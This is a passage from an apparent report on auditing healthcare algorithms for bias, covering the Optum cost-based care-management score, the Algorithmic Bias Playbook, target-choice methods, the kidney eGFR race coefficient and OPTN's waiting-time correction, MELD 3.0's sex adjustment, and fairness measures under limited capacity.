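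The audit's best-known finding is that 17.7% of the patients above the automatic cut-off were Black, and that without the bias, 46.5% would have been. To get the higher figure, the researchers simulated swapping a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next two patients in line were equally sick.

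In Joan Pratt's network, the last White patient with a place might have two conditions and the first Black patient without a place might have five, so they swap. The next pair have three and four, so they swap as well. The pair after that have three each, so the swapping stops.

The 46.5% figure shows how large the gap was, but a hospital that changes its target should not expect to reach it. The swaps behind the figure relied on patients' actual health during the year that the score was meant to predict, which no model could have known in advance. They also never brought in a sick White patient from below the cut-off. Commentators nevertheless often treat 46.5% as the result of choosing a better target. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), for example, says that a closer measure of need would have raised the share to that level.

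### Retraining on other targets

To test the effect of changing the target, the researchers built three new models in the same way, again without race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table shows the share of each outcome found among the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

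| Target of the model | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients, a reasonable concern for a finance director, but the two models were almost equal at finding patients with high avoidable costs. Avoidable cost should matter more to the finance director because care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies. The model trained on avoidable cost did better than the total-cost model on both avoidable cost and illness. On these figures, even a hospital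 that cared only about saving money through fewer emergencies had little reason to predict total cost.

### How far the finding reaches

The audit covered one algorithm at one hospital and compared only two racial groups. The algorithm's maker later repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country and found the bias there too. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

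Other products probably have the same fault, because predicting cost was standard practice. The Society of Actuaries, for example, compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. Each product still needs its own audit, since the size of the gap depends on the patients and on how their health system treats them.

The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. It gives high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure and leaves out undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients are more likely to go undiagnosed, the true gap in health is larger than the audit found.

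A more serious limit is that the audit measured patients' need rather than how much the programme would help them. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the neediest patients will benefit most, and their main comparison depends on the same assumption. They did not test whether care management works for the patients it enrols, which takes a different kind of study.

### What the industry has done since

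Senator Wyden (2024) identified the maker as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. According to a 2019 news report collected in the AI Incident Database, Optum confirmed the researchers' results but called their conclusion "misleading". It said the cost model was only one of many things meant to guide selection, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise.

Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%. Doctors' expertise may have improved the selection in other ways, but it did little to correct this bias.

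New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. Milliman (2020), a competitor, tested its own risk models for racial bias with measures similar to the study's. This is a good sign, but a vendor's test of its own product needs an outside check.

It is hard to tell how much has changed in practice. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told a Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today" and that many developers still sold predictors of cost as predictors of "health risks" or "health needs". KFF Health News' *The Health 202* reported that Obermeyer, who led the audit, also said it was unclear whether the audited algorithm was still on the market. A hospital's patients would have little chance of finding out themselves.

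More hospitals now say they check for bias. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals, 61% evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. For 2024, Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* gives 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. These figures come from different analyses, so some of the increase may reflect different counting methods. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology office, reports that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models. A hospital could also answer "yes" after checking only that its cost model predicted cost equally well for Black and White patients, a check the Optum algorithm would have passed.

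### The steps of the Playbook

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, turned the method into a manual for hospitals, insurers and regulators. They call the goal the "ideal target" and the variable that the model predicts the "actual target". The manual has four steps:

1. List every algorithm that the organisation uses or is developing, and put a senior person in charge of the list. Staff often don't think of a score as an algorithm, so it helps to search the health-record system for words such as "risk", "index" and "score".
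2. Screen each algorithm for bias. Write down its goal, its target and any reason why the two might differ by group, then test the most worrying ones on data.
3. Retrain a biased model on a target closer to the goal and repeat the test. If that isn't possible, look for better data, and if that fails too, suspend the algorithm.
4. Set up a permanent team to document every model's goal and target, give staff a safe way to report concerns, and repeat the audits.

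Finding the target in step 2 can take persistence. In the manual's example, a manager says that the hospital's "risk engine" predicts risk. The auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to discover that the engine predicts next year's spending.

The main test is a chart that anyone can draw in a spreadsheet. The auditor sorts patients by score into equal bands, such as tenths, and plots the average of the measured goal against score band, with a separate line for each group and error bars to show uncertainty. If the lines overlap, patients with the same score have similar needs on average, whichever group they belong to. If one group's line is higher, its members must be in greater need to get the same score. When places are limited, the gap matters most around the cut-off. Comparing patients in a narrow band there is safer than comparing everyone above the cut-off, because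 one group may have more members with extreme scores.

The auditor should draw the chart several times, using a different measure of the goal each time. Every health measure misses people who never reach a clinic, but different measures miss them in different ways, so a gap that appears with most measures is hard to dismiss. It is best to choose the measures before looking at any charts. If the records don't include race, the manual suggests estimating it from surnames and addresses. These estimates are accurate enough for comparing groups but not for classifying individuals.

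Obermeyer and colleagues found mismatches in many tools besides care-management scores:

| Use | Goal | Target | Why groups may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Find conditions that need immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient is likely to use | Equally urgent patients use different amounts depending on race and insurance |
| Clinic scheduling | Predict who will choose to miss an appointment | Any missed appointment | Some patients miss appointments because they can't get there |
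| Discharge from hospital | Find patients who can't manage at home without help | Physical mobility | The same loss of mobility is harder for people with little money |

A target can also differ from the goal because it covers too short a period. For instance, the score that ranks British patients for liver transplants counts survival over only five years.

The right test depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In emergency triage, quickly checking a patient who turns out to be fine does little harm, so the auditor should concentrate on urgent cases that the tool misses. Researchers asked emergency doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would never want to miss, and found that the existing triage index identified them much more often in White patients than in Black patients. Places in care management are limited, so it matters both when the tool selects patients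 who don't need one and when it misses patients who do.

Retraining sometimes requires new data. One organisation wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes, but many patients had never had the blood test that would identify them. The organisation is training a model on patients who have been tested, using it to find untested patients at high risk, and planning to send those patients home test kits. Early results suggest that the untested patients at high risk are disproportionately people of colour and from poorer neighbourhoods.

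### When an extra input makes the score worse

The Playbook tells auditors to focus more on the target than on the inputs. That is the right priority, but inputs can matter a lot when the target is flawed. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proved that an extra input can make a model better at predicting its target but worse at predicting the goal. Developers risk this when they follow the usual practice of giving a model all the data they have, in the belief that useless inputs do no harm.

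Past spending is a likely example. Suppose two patients have identical diagnoses, but the first cost $20,000 last year and the second cost $5,000. The first will probably cost more next year too, because people who get a lot of care tend to keep getting it. But the first may be no more likely to get sicker, and the second may be in more danger after going without treatment. Adding past spending to the model would move the first patient up the list for a reason unrelated to need.

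The condition is that, among patients who are alike on all the other inputs, the extra input goes up with the target and down with the goal, or the reverse. The same result follows if the input has no relationship with the goal at all. In those cases, leaving the input out gives better predictions of the goal. The proof covers models in which the input adds a fixed amount to the prediction for each unit, and it follows from a more general formula:

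$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat{Y}_{X,Z}-Y)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(\hat{Y}_{X}-Y)^2]=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y'\mid X)]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y'\mid X,Z)]-2\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{Y}_{X,Z},Y\mid X)]$$

$Y$ is the goal, $Y'$ is the target, $X$ is the set of existing inputs and $Z$ is the extra input. $\hat{Y}_{X}$ and $\hat{Y}_{X,Z}$ are the predictions without and with $Z$. The left side is the increase in squared error about the goal when the developer adds $Z$, so a positive number means harm. On the right, the difference between the two variance terms is the improvement in predicting the target, which is never negative. The covariance term measures whether the fuller model's predictions rise and fall with the goal among patients who are alike on $X$. If they don't, nothing offsets the error added by the variance terms.

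The formula also implies that an input can do harm even when it is related to the goal in the same direction as to the target, if its relation to the goal is too weak. Suppose half of a group of equally ill patients are high spenders. On a common scale, they end up 10 points above the low spenders on the target but only 3 points above them on the goal. Without past spending as an input, the model predicts the group average for everyone and is wrong about the goal by 1.5 points. With it, the model predicts 5 points above average for high spenders and 5 points below for low spenders. The correct adjustment is 1.5 points, so the error grows to 3.5. In this simple setting, the input does harm whenever the difference in the goal is less than half the difference in the target.

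Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the care-management data, released by Obermeyer and colleagues, which imitates the statistical patterns of the real records without exposing any patient. They compared two models that predicted future cost. The larger model used 150 inputs covering current health, past spending, age, sex and race, while the smaller one used only the 128 inputs about current health. The researchers then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every capacity they tried, the smaller model found more of these high-need patients and selected more Black patients.

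An auditor can recommend this when a vendor refuses to change the target. Milliman's models already leave out past cost, because patients who receive too much care would otherwise look sicker than they are. But the auditor can't verify the condition without some measure of the goal, and an operator with that measure for every patient would usually do better to predict it directly. The method is most useful when the operator can measure the goal for a sample of patients that is too small to train a model but large enough to compare two models. When the target differs from the goal only by random error, the usual advice is correct and more inputs generally help.

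### Comparing several possible targets

Often several targets seem reasonable, and the auditor has to help choose between them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes AEquity, a method for comparing targets on a small sample before building a full model. For each target, AEquity checks whether the Black patients who would count as high-risk are similar to the White patients who would.

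The method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records and then reconstruct them. The researchers train one on each group and measure how quickly its errors fall as they add more patients. From the resulting curve, they calculate how hard the group is to learn, expressed as the base-2 logarithm of a sample size. If the values for Black and White high-risk patients differ, the target probably selects different kinds of people in each group. The preferred target is the one with the smallest difference.

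Gulamali and colleagues tried it on 1,024 patients from the care-management data, half Black and half White. With total cost as the target, the difference among high-risk patients was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.52), which means one group needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. With chronic conditions as the target, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Among low-risk patients, some difference remained with every target, but it was smallest for chronic conditions.

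The method reached the same answer as the 2019 audit using about 3% of the data, which could help a developer who has few records. But a model can select similar groups without selecting the right patients. One that predicted mild hay fever might pick out very similar Black and White patients, and it would be useless for choosing who needs a nurse. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't identify the cause of a difference, and that once it finds a distorted target, someone with medical expertise still has to supply a better one. An auditor with a full set of records should start with the Playbook's chart, which is more direct and much easier to explain to a hospital board.

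Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, examine which patients' places depend on the choice of target. Their method combines predictions of several targets into one score, then searches through the possible weights to find which patients would get a place under all of them, some of them or none. It also calculates the highest and lowest share of places that a group could receive. In tests based on the care-management data, the choice of target could affect who was selected considerably more than the choice between near-equally accurate models of one target.

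An auditor can do a rough version by ranking the patients in Joan's network by cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions in turn, then by a few combinations of them. If 180 patients are in the top 300 every time, their places are easy to defend. The other 120 places depend on which ranking is used, and the auditor should find out who chose it and why.

### Who chose the goal

All these methods take the goal as given. Ragnedda and Ruiu object that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen its objective "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They call this "bias laundering". The institution turns a political decision about what to predict into a technical target, and once that target passes a technical test, the public sees the decision with an auditor's approval.

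The objection is strong, because label bias is always relative to a goal. Suppose Joan's network rewrote its goal as "offer the 300 places to the patients who will cost the most next year". A cost model would then have no label bias, since its target would match the goal exactly. The auditor would have nothing to report, even though the same patients would miss out.

Asking why the network has a particular goal sometimes exposes the problem. If it wants to find expensive patients to save money, it should look for costs that a nurse could prevent, and the retraining results show that a total-cost model is worse at that. But if the network openly prefers to save money even when sicker patients miss out, no statistical test can show that this preference is wrong.

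The auditor has no authority to replace the algorithm's goal, but can make the choice of goal explicit. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest recording who defined the problem, which alternatives they considered, and what would happen without the algorithm. They also suggest that audits examine who controls the system, who benefits from it, who bears its errors, and whether the people affected can challenge a decision. They have not tested these questions in a real audit, but an auditor could answer most of them using only documents and interviews.

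The auditor can also test the ranking against goals that patients or clinicians would defend, and report how many places would go to different people under each. The conclusion should give the public enough detail to argue with the board. For example, it might say, "The score ranks patients accurately by expected cost, which the board chose in March without consulting patients. Ranking by illness would give 110 of the 300 places to different people." Saying only that the score is fair would claim too much.

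## Checking who enters the queue and how they are measured

The Playbook's chart can only include patients who have a score. Patients whom no doctor referred are missing from it, and those who joined the list late appear only from the day they joined. Measurement errors are also hard to spot, because the software ranks patients by whatever number the hospital recorded.

Among Black candidates who joined the American kidney waiting list in the year to July 2022, 23.7% received a kidney from a deceased donor within a year, compared with 20.6% of White candidates, according to Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*. Many of these Black candidates probably moved up quickly because they joined the list late, with years of waiting time already counted. About three-quarters of the Black candidates who joined in the two years to July 2022 had already started dialysis,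 and time on dialysis counts as waiting time even if the patient joins the list later. An auditor who saw only the transplant rates might conclude that the list favoured Black patients.

### The kidney equation and the cut-off of 20

Kidneys filter waste from the blood, and the glomerular filtration rate measures how fast they do it. Measuring it directly takes an injection and several timed samples of blood and urine, so doctors normally use an estimate, the eGFR. A laboratory calculates it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. In adults under 60, a normal eGFR is above 90 millilitres a minute. Patients whose eGFR is below 15 eventually need dialysis or a transplant to survive.

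The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets American transplant policy, lets a hospital register a patient at any time. But the patient starts to gain waiting time only when their eGFR is 20 or lower or they start dialysis, as Poff (2022) explains in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*, a briefing for the network's board. Waiting time weighs heavily in the ranking, so a patient who reaches 20 later may also get a kidney later.

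For years, two widely used equations multiplied the result for Black patients by 1.159 or 1.210, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). Earlier studies had found higher creatinine levels in Black participants, which the researchers attributed to greater average muscle mass.

Suppose a Black patient on the list has an eGFR of 18 without the coefficient. With the smaller coefficient, the laboratory reports

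$$18 \times 1.159 = 20.9$$

Suppose a Black patient's estimated kidney function (eGFR) is 18 without the race coefficient. Applying the smaller coefficient, 1.159, raises it to 20.9, and applying the larger, 1.210, raises it to 21.8. Both figures are above 20, so the patient accrues no waiting time for a transplant, while a White patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine already does. The Black patient's eGFR without the coefficient has to fall to 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159) or 16.5 (20 ÷ 1.210) before waiting time starts to accrue. If it falls by 2 a year, the patient loses about 1.4 years of waiting time with the smaller coefficient and 1.7 with the larger.

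An auditor who re-ran the ranking software would have found nothing wrong, because the software applied the same cut-off to everyone and the difference arose in the laboratory.

*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the coefficient made the estimates worse, using 311 Black adults with kidney disease whose filtration rate had also been measured directly. Among those with a measured rate of 20 to 25, just above the cut-off, the estimate was on average 5.1 too high with the coefficient and 1.3 too high without it. The 1.3 error was small enough to be chance. In a larger group of 1,616 Black patients, the median time for the estimate to fall below 20 was 13.9 years with the coefficient and 12.0 years without it.

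Higher up the scale, however, the coefficient made the estimate more accurate. Among people with a measured rate of 40 to 45, the estimate was almost exactly right with the coefficient and 5.9 too low without it. Across the whole range the researchers studied, the estimate was on average 3.1 too high with the coefficient and 1.7 too low without it, which makes the coefficient look less harmful than it was near 20. As with the Playbook's chart, the comparison close to the cut-off matters most.

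Leaving race out doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Zelnick and colleagues also tried an equation that has no race coefficient and uses the protein cystatin C instead of creatinine. Its estimates were 5.6 too high on average. Their study included only Black participants, so it can't show how the errors compare with those in other groups.

### Giving the time back

OPTN banned equations with a race term in July 2022. The ban helped new candidates but did not restore the waiting time that people already on the list had lost. From January 2023, the network required every kidney transplant programme to review its list within a year and apply for extra waiting time for each Black candidate whom the old equations had delayed. The committees behind the policy had first proposed a voluntary review because they expected hospitals to object to the work, but public commenters strongly favoured a compulsory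 one.

To qualify, a candidate needs a dated laboratory result that was above 20 with the coefficient but would have been 20 or lower without it. A result of 22 that recalculates to 19 is enough, and waiting time then runs from the date of that test. A result of 14 that recalculates to 11 is not enough, because both values are below 20.

Committee members disagreed about whether to include candidates on dialysis. Some wanted to exclude them because late referral happens to patients of every race and may have nothing to do with the equation. Others replied that an inflated eGFR could itself cause a late referral. The committees decided to include these candidates but required the laboratory evidence.

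That compromise is still awkward because the new date can be earlier than the day the candidate joined the list, whereas other candidates get no credit for a low eGFR before they joined. In effect, the policy assumes that a doctor who saw an eGFR of 19 instead of 22 would have registered the patient straight away. This is generous to some candidates, but the alternative would have given nothing to those whose doctors were waiting for the eGFR to fall to 20.

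### What happened to transplant rates

Khazanchi and colleagues published an evaluation of the correction in March 2026, covering 181,314 adult candidates, of whom 56,344 were Black. HCPLive reports that 21,119 candidates gained time, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years.

The researchers used an interrupted time series. In this design, they calculate the transplant rate in each period, usually a month, and fit a line to the rates before the policy. Extending the line gives an estimate of what would have happened without the policy, and they compare the actual rates with it. The standard equation is

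$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 P_t + \beta_3 (t-t_0)P_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$Y_t$ is the transplant rate in month $t$, and $t_0$ is the month the policy began. $P_t$ is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards. $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ describe the line before the policy, $\beta_2$ is the jump when the policy starts, and $\beta_3$ is the change in slope. $\varepsilon_t$ is the variation the line doesn't explain.

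The transplant rate among Black candidates jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month. The rate among other candidates did not jump significantly, and it fell at the same pace.

In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund attributes the levelling off to the end of a one-time restoration of waiting time. That explains why there was no further rise but not why there was a decline, since candidates who had no waiting time restored had the same decline.

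The design's weakness is that something else may have changed at about the same time. Comparing Black candidates with other candidates helps account for general changes, such as a rise in donations, which should have raised the rate for both groups. The comparison helps less with changes that affected mainly Black candidates. The ban on the old equations had come only five months earlier and was still changing who joined the list. OPTN had also just told hospitals to review their Black candidates' records, and staff may have fixed other problems they found. According to Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention*, the study's data start in January 2022, so the earlier trend is based on only 12 months of data, which is too short a period to separate a trend from seasonal variation.

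Transplants from living donors did not change significantly in either group, which makes these other explanations less likely. Waiting time affects who gets a kidney from a deceased donor, but a living donor usually gives to a particular person.

The effect on candidates of other races is harder to judge. In a commentary quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test*, L. Ebony Boulware of Wake Forest University wrote that the findings suggest no harm to them. But if the supply of kidneys had been fixed, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have meant a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 for the other candidates, who were more than twice as numerous. The confidence interval for the other candidates runs from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7, so a small loss is still possible, and a growing supply of kidneys may have hidden some of the effect.

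Lyden, Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, after adjusting for candidates' age, diagnosis, time on dialysis and other characteristics. The transplant rate rose for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list fell in both groups, with no apparent difference between them. There was therefore no sign yet that the correction had saved lives, and most candidates who had gained waiting time were still waiting for a transplant.

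A before-and-after comparison would have been much weaker evidence. Li reports that Black candidates' chance of a deceased-donor transplant within a year of joining the waiting list rose by 3.2 percentage points after the 2022 ban. Asian candidates' chance rose by slightly more, although the old coefficient had never applied to them.

### Who missed out

In the first year, 32% of Black candidates' listings gained time, according to research by Jesse Schold described in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026). The share varied between transplant centres. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the low national figure was a surprise and suggested two reasons for it. Some patients don't find out they have kidney disease until their kidneys fail, so they have no earlier test results. Some hospitals also have more staff to look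 for old results, which may be in a different health system elsewhere in the country.

Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) followed the process at one large Chicago transplant centre in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. Of 274 Black patients eligible for consideration, 109 received extra time, gaining a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records they needed. Of the other 61 patients, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had come off the list and nine had died.

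Some of these 104 people may have lost years to the coefficient and others nothing, and the hospital can't tell which without the records. The correction therefore reached between 51% and 100% of the people still waiting who were owed time. The figure is 51% (109 of 213) if all 104 lost time, and 100% if none did.

Patients who gained time and those who didn't were similar in insurance, education and neighbourhood deprivation. The clearest difference was that patients who gained nothing were more likely to have blood tests only from their time on dialysis (52.7% against 33.0%), which is usually too late to show when their kidney function passed 20. Schold suggests that people with better access to care have more old test results. If so, a correction that depends on those results gives the most help to Black patients who already had the best access to care.

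OPTN's data can't show how many people missed out. The policy's working group originally favoured making hospitals submit a list of all their Black candidates, eligible or not. The committees dropped the idea because it would have required another public consultation and delayed the correction. Instead, they required only a statement from each hospital that it had done the review. The network also doesn't record which equation a hospital used, according to OPTN's *For professionals*, and it collects an eGFR only if it is 20 or lower. Its data therefore leave out the results that would identify patients whom the coefficient kept just above the cut-off.

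The correction also does not help anyone who never joined the list. If a doctor saw an eGFR of 22, decided a referral was not urgent and never made one, the patient may have died without appearing in any of these figures.

### Extra points for women on the liver list

American transplant hospitals rank most adult liver candidates by MELD, a score from 6 to 40 that uses blood tests to estimate the risk of dying within three months. One of the tests measures creatinine. Women produce less creatinine than men on average because they have less muscle, so the same result indicates worse kidney function in a woman. Earlier versions of the score did not adjust for this. Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026) report in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* that the version in use until 2023 understated women's risk by up to 2.4 points.

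*Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation*, a German study, found the same problem among patients who received a liver without needing dialysis. The women's creatinine was lower than the men's (0.94 against 1.04 milligrams per decilitre), but their eGFR was much worse (52.1 against 69.0). This evidence is partly circular, because eGFR is an estimate that adjusts creatinine for sex. Deaths are a more independent check, and Di Napoli and colleagues found that men on the American waiting list had about a 10% lower risk of death within 180 days than women, after adjusting for MELD score, age and race.

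MELD 3.0 replaced the older version in July 2023. It gives every woman 1.33 extra points, adds a blood protein called albumin and counts any creatinine level above 3.0 as 3.0. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024) set out the formula in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{MELD 3.0} ={}& 1.33\ (\text{if female}) + 4.56\ln(\text{bilirubin}) + 0.82(137-\text{Na})\\ &- 0.24(137-\text{Na})\ln(\text{bilirubin}) + 9.09\ln(\text{INR}) + 11.14\ln(\text{creatinine})\\ &+ 1.85(3.5-\text{albumin}) - 1.83(3.5-\text{albumin})\ln(\text{creatinine}) + 6\end{aligned}$$

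Na is the sodium level, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and ln is the natural logarithm. An auditor can use the formula to check whether the 1.33 extra points for women are about right. When the German researchers converted women's creatinine to the level expected in a man with the same kidney function, the average rose from 0.94 to 1.19. In the middle of the creatinine range, with albumin at 3.5, that proportional increase is worth 11.14 × ln(1.19 ÷ 0.94), or about 2.6 points. The extra points offset roughly half of that. A woman with a creatinine level of 5 also gets them, although the formula caps creatinine at 3.0 and so already treats her the same as a man with equally poor kidney function.

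Dale and colleagues object to the use of race and sex as categories in organ scores, which they say lacks a biological basis and makes it harder to tell evidence-based models from discrimination. They also want the 1.33 points for women re-examined in case they over-correct. The first objection is mostly wrong for sex. Men tend to have more muscle than women, so the same creatinine result can mean different things in each, as Dale and colleagues themselves mention. But sex is only a rough guide to muscle. A muscular woman gets points she may not need, and a man who has lost most of his muscle gets none, though his creatinine is misleading for the same reason.

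There are more precise ways to correct the score. *Revising the MELD Score to Address Sex-Bias in Liver Transplant Prioritization* tested converting each woman's creatinine to its male equivalent. Among 242 German women with scores between 15 and 20, the conversion would have raised 31.3% above 20. Di Napoli and colleagues suggest using eGFR instead of creatinine. They also point out that women shorter than 166 centimetres die more often while waiting, and that a typical donor's liver may be the wrong size for a woman, which better blood tests won't solve.

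Within a year, OPTN removed race from the kidney calculation and added sex to the liver score. These decisions are consistent if the aim is to measure how ill each patient is, because the race coefficient made kidney estimates less accurate around the cut-off and ignoring sex made the liver score less accurate for women. An auditor who objected to every use of group membership would have rightly opposed the race coefficient, but would also have opposed a change that corrected the liver score for women.

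Women's access to transplants has improved since the change. In early monitoring by SRTR, the American transplant registry, their transplant rate rose from 92 to 106 per 100 person-years, while men's stayed at 102. In 2024 the rates were 108.8 for women and 111.8 for men, according to Kwong, Lake and colleagues in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. Women were still more likely to die before a transplant, with 15.0 deaths per 100 patient-years compared with 12.4 for men. The supply of livers also grew over this period, so the new score may not be the only cause of the higher transplant rate.

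Di Napoli and colleagues conclude that MELD 3.0 has failed to close the survival gap between women and men, but their data are less clear. Before the change, 92.9% of women and 93.9% of men survived 180 days on the list. Afterwards, 92.3% of women and 92.8% of men did. The gap roughly halved because men's survival fell further than women's, though the reduction was not statistically significant. The researchers also say both periods lasted 443 days, but the dates they give are about 320 and 420 days apart. A simulation before the launch had predicted only 62 fewer deaths out of 7,850, so a clear difference after about a year was unlikely.

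### Checks on entry and measurement

To check referral, the auditor needs to count the people who could have entered the pool, using a source outside the scheme. For a kidney list, regional laboratory records would show whose eGFR had fallen to 20. The auditor can then work out what share of each group doctors referred and how long referral took. The auditor should recalculate the eGFR from the original creatinine results, because the reported figures may contain the error the auditor is looking for. For Joan Pratt's network, emergency admissions would show some of the chronically ill people who aren't registered.

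If members of one group are usually sicker than others on the day they join the queue, they have probably joined later than they should have. Li uses a measure of this kind, finding that the share of Black candidates who joined before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6% after the ban on the old equations. The auditor should also measure waits from the date when patients became medically eligible, because counting only from the day of joining makes the waits of people who joined late look shorter than they were.

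Cases with missing records need their own category. Hospitals easily confuse having no evidence that a patient qualifies with having evidence that the patient doesn't, and the difference matters most for patients who have had little care. The auditor should count each category by group, then calculate the result twice, first as if all the missing cases qualified and then as if none did. If the results differ, the priority is to find more records, starting with the group that has the fewest.

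For measurement error, the auditor compares the recorded figure with a better measurement in a sample of patients from each group:

$$b_g = \mathbb{E}[M - T \mid T \approx c,\ G = g]$$

$M$ is the recorded figure, $T$ the better measurement, $c$ the cut-off and $G$ the patient's group. $b_g$ is the average error among patients in group $g$ whose true condition is close to the cut-off. If $b_g$ differs between groups, equally ill patients are getting different figures on average. The auditor can then correct the figures, run the ranking again and count how many patients change places. That count is more meaningful to a hospital board than an error in millilitres a minute.

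The better measurement has to be accurate in every group, and the cystatin C result shows that a newer test may not be. Where no physical test exists, as in home-care assessments, two trained assessors can score the same people separately. Comparing their scores shows how unreliable the measurement is, but it doesn't reveal a prejudice they share.

Any correction by group also depends on how the hospital records group membership. Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reply*, a letter that discusses transgender candidates, that when MELD 3.0 began, OPTN replaced its "Gender" field with "Birth sex" and added a separate field for the sex used in the score. On the kidney list, only candidates registered as Black or African American can regain waiting time. A laboratory may have applied the race coefficient to someone whom the transplant hospital registered under another race. That person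 regains no time unless somebody notices and corrects the entry. Comparing laboratory and hospital records for a few hundred patients would show how often this happens.

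## Measuring differences between groups when places are limited

With a sound measure of need and complete records, an auditor can compare how places were distributed between groups. Different methods of comparison can give different answers about which group did worse. For example, a hypothetical clinic has 1,000 patients and 100 places in a care programme. Group A has 800 patients, 120 of them in need, and group B has 200 patients, 60 of them in need. The clinic gives its places to the 100 patients with the highest scores, of whom 70 are from A (56 in need) and 30 are from B (24 in need).

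### Five measures

Four of the usual measures can be calculated from just four counts for each group $g$: the number of patients ($N_g$), the number in need ($n_g$), the number who get a place ($s_g$), and the number in need who get a place ($h_g$).

$$\text{selection rate}=\frac{s_g}{N_g}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{h_g}{s_g}$$

$$\text{coverage of need}=\frac{h_g}{n_g}\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{s_g-h_g}{N_g-n_g}$$

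The false positive rate is the share of people not in need who get a place anyway. The fifth measure, calibration by group, also needs the scores. If the score $r$ is a predicted chance of being in need, it is calibrated in every group when

$$\Pr(\text{need}\mid \text{score}=r,\ \text{group}=g)=r$$

The table gives the other four measures for the clinic, first with 100 places and then with 50, after a budget cut.

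| | A, 100 places | B, 100 places | A, 50 places | B, 50 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a place | 70 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Of whom in need | 56 | 24 | 36 | 9 |
| Selection rate | 8.75% | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage of need | 46.7% | 40% | 30% | 15% |
| False positive rate | 2.1% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

With 100 places, the clinic's manager could truthfully tell the board that B's patients are much more likely to get a place, or that the programme picks equally well in both groups. A patients' organisation could truthfully reply that people in need are less likely to get help if they belong to B.

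After the cut, a person in need is twice as likely to get a place in A as in B. An audit that checked only selection rates and precision would miss this difference, because both are equal across the groups. The algorithm is the same, but the cut-off has moved up to a range of scores that few of B's patients reach. A finding about group differences therefore holds only for the capacity at which the auditor made it, and a clinic that expects a budget cut should also ask for the figures at the lower capacity.

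### The patients near the cut-off

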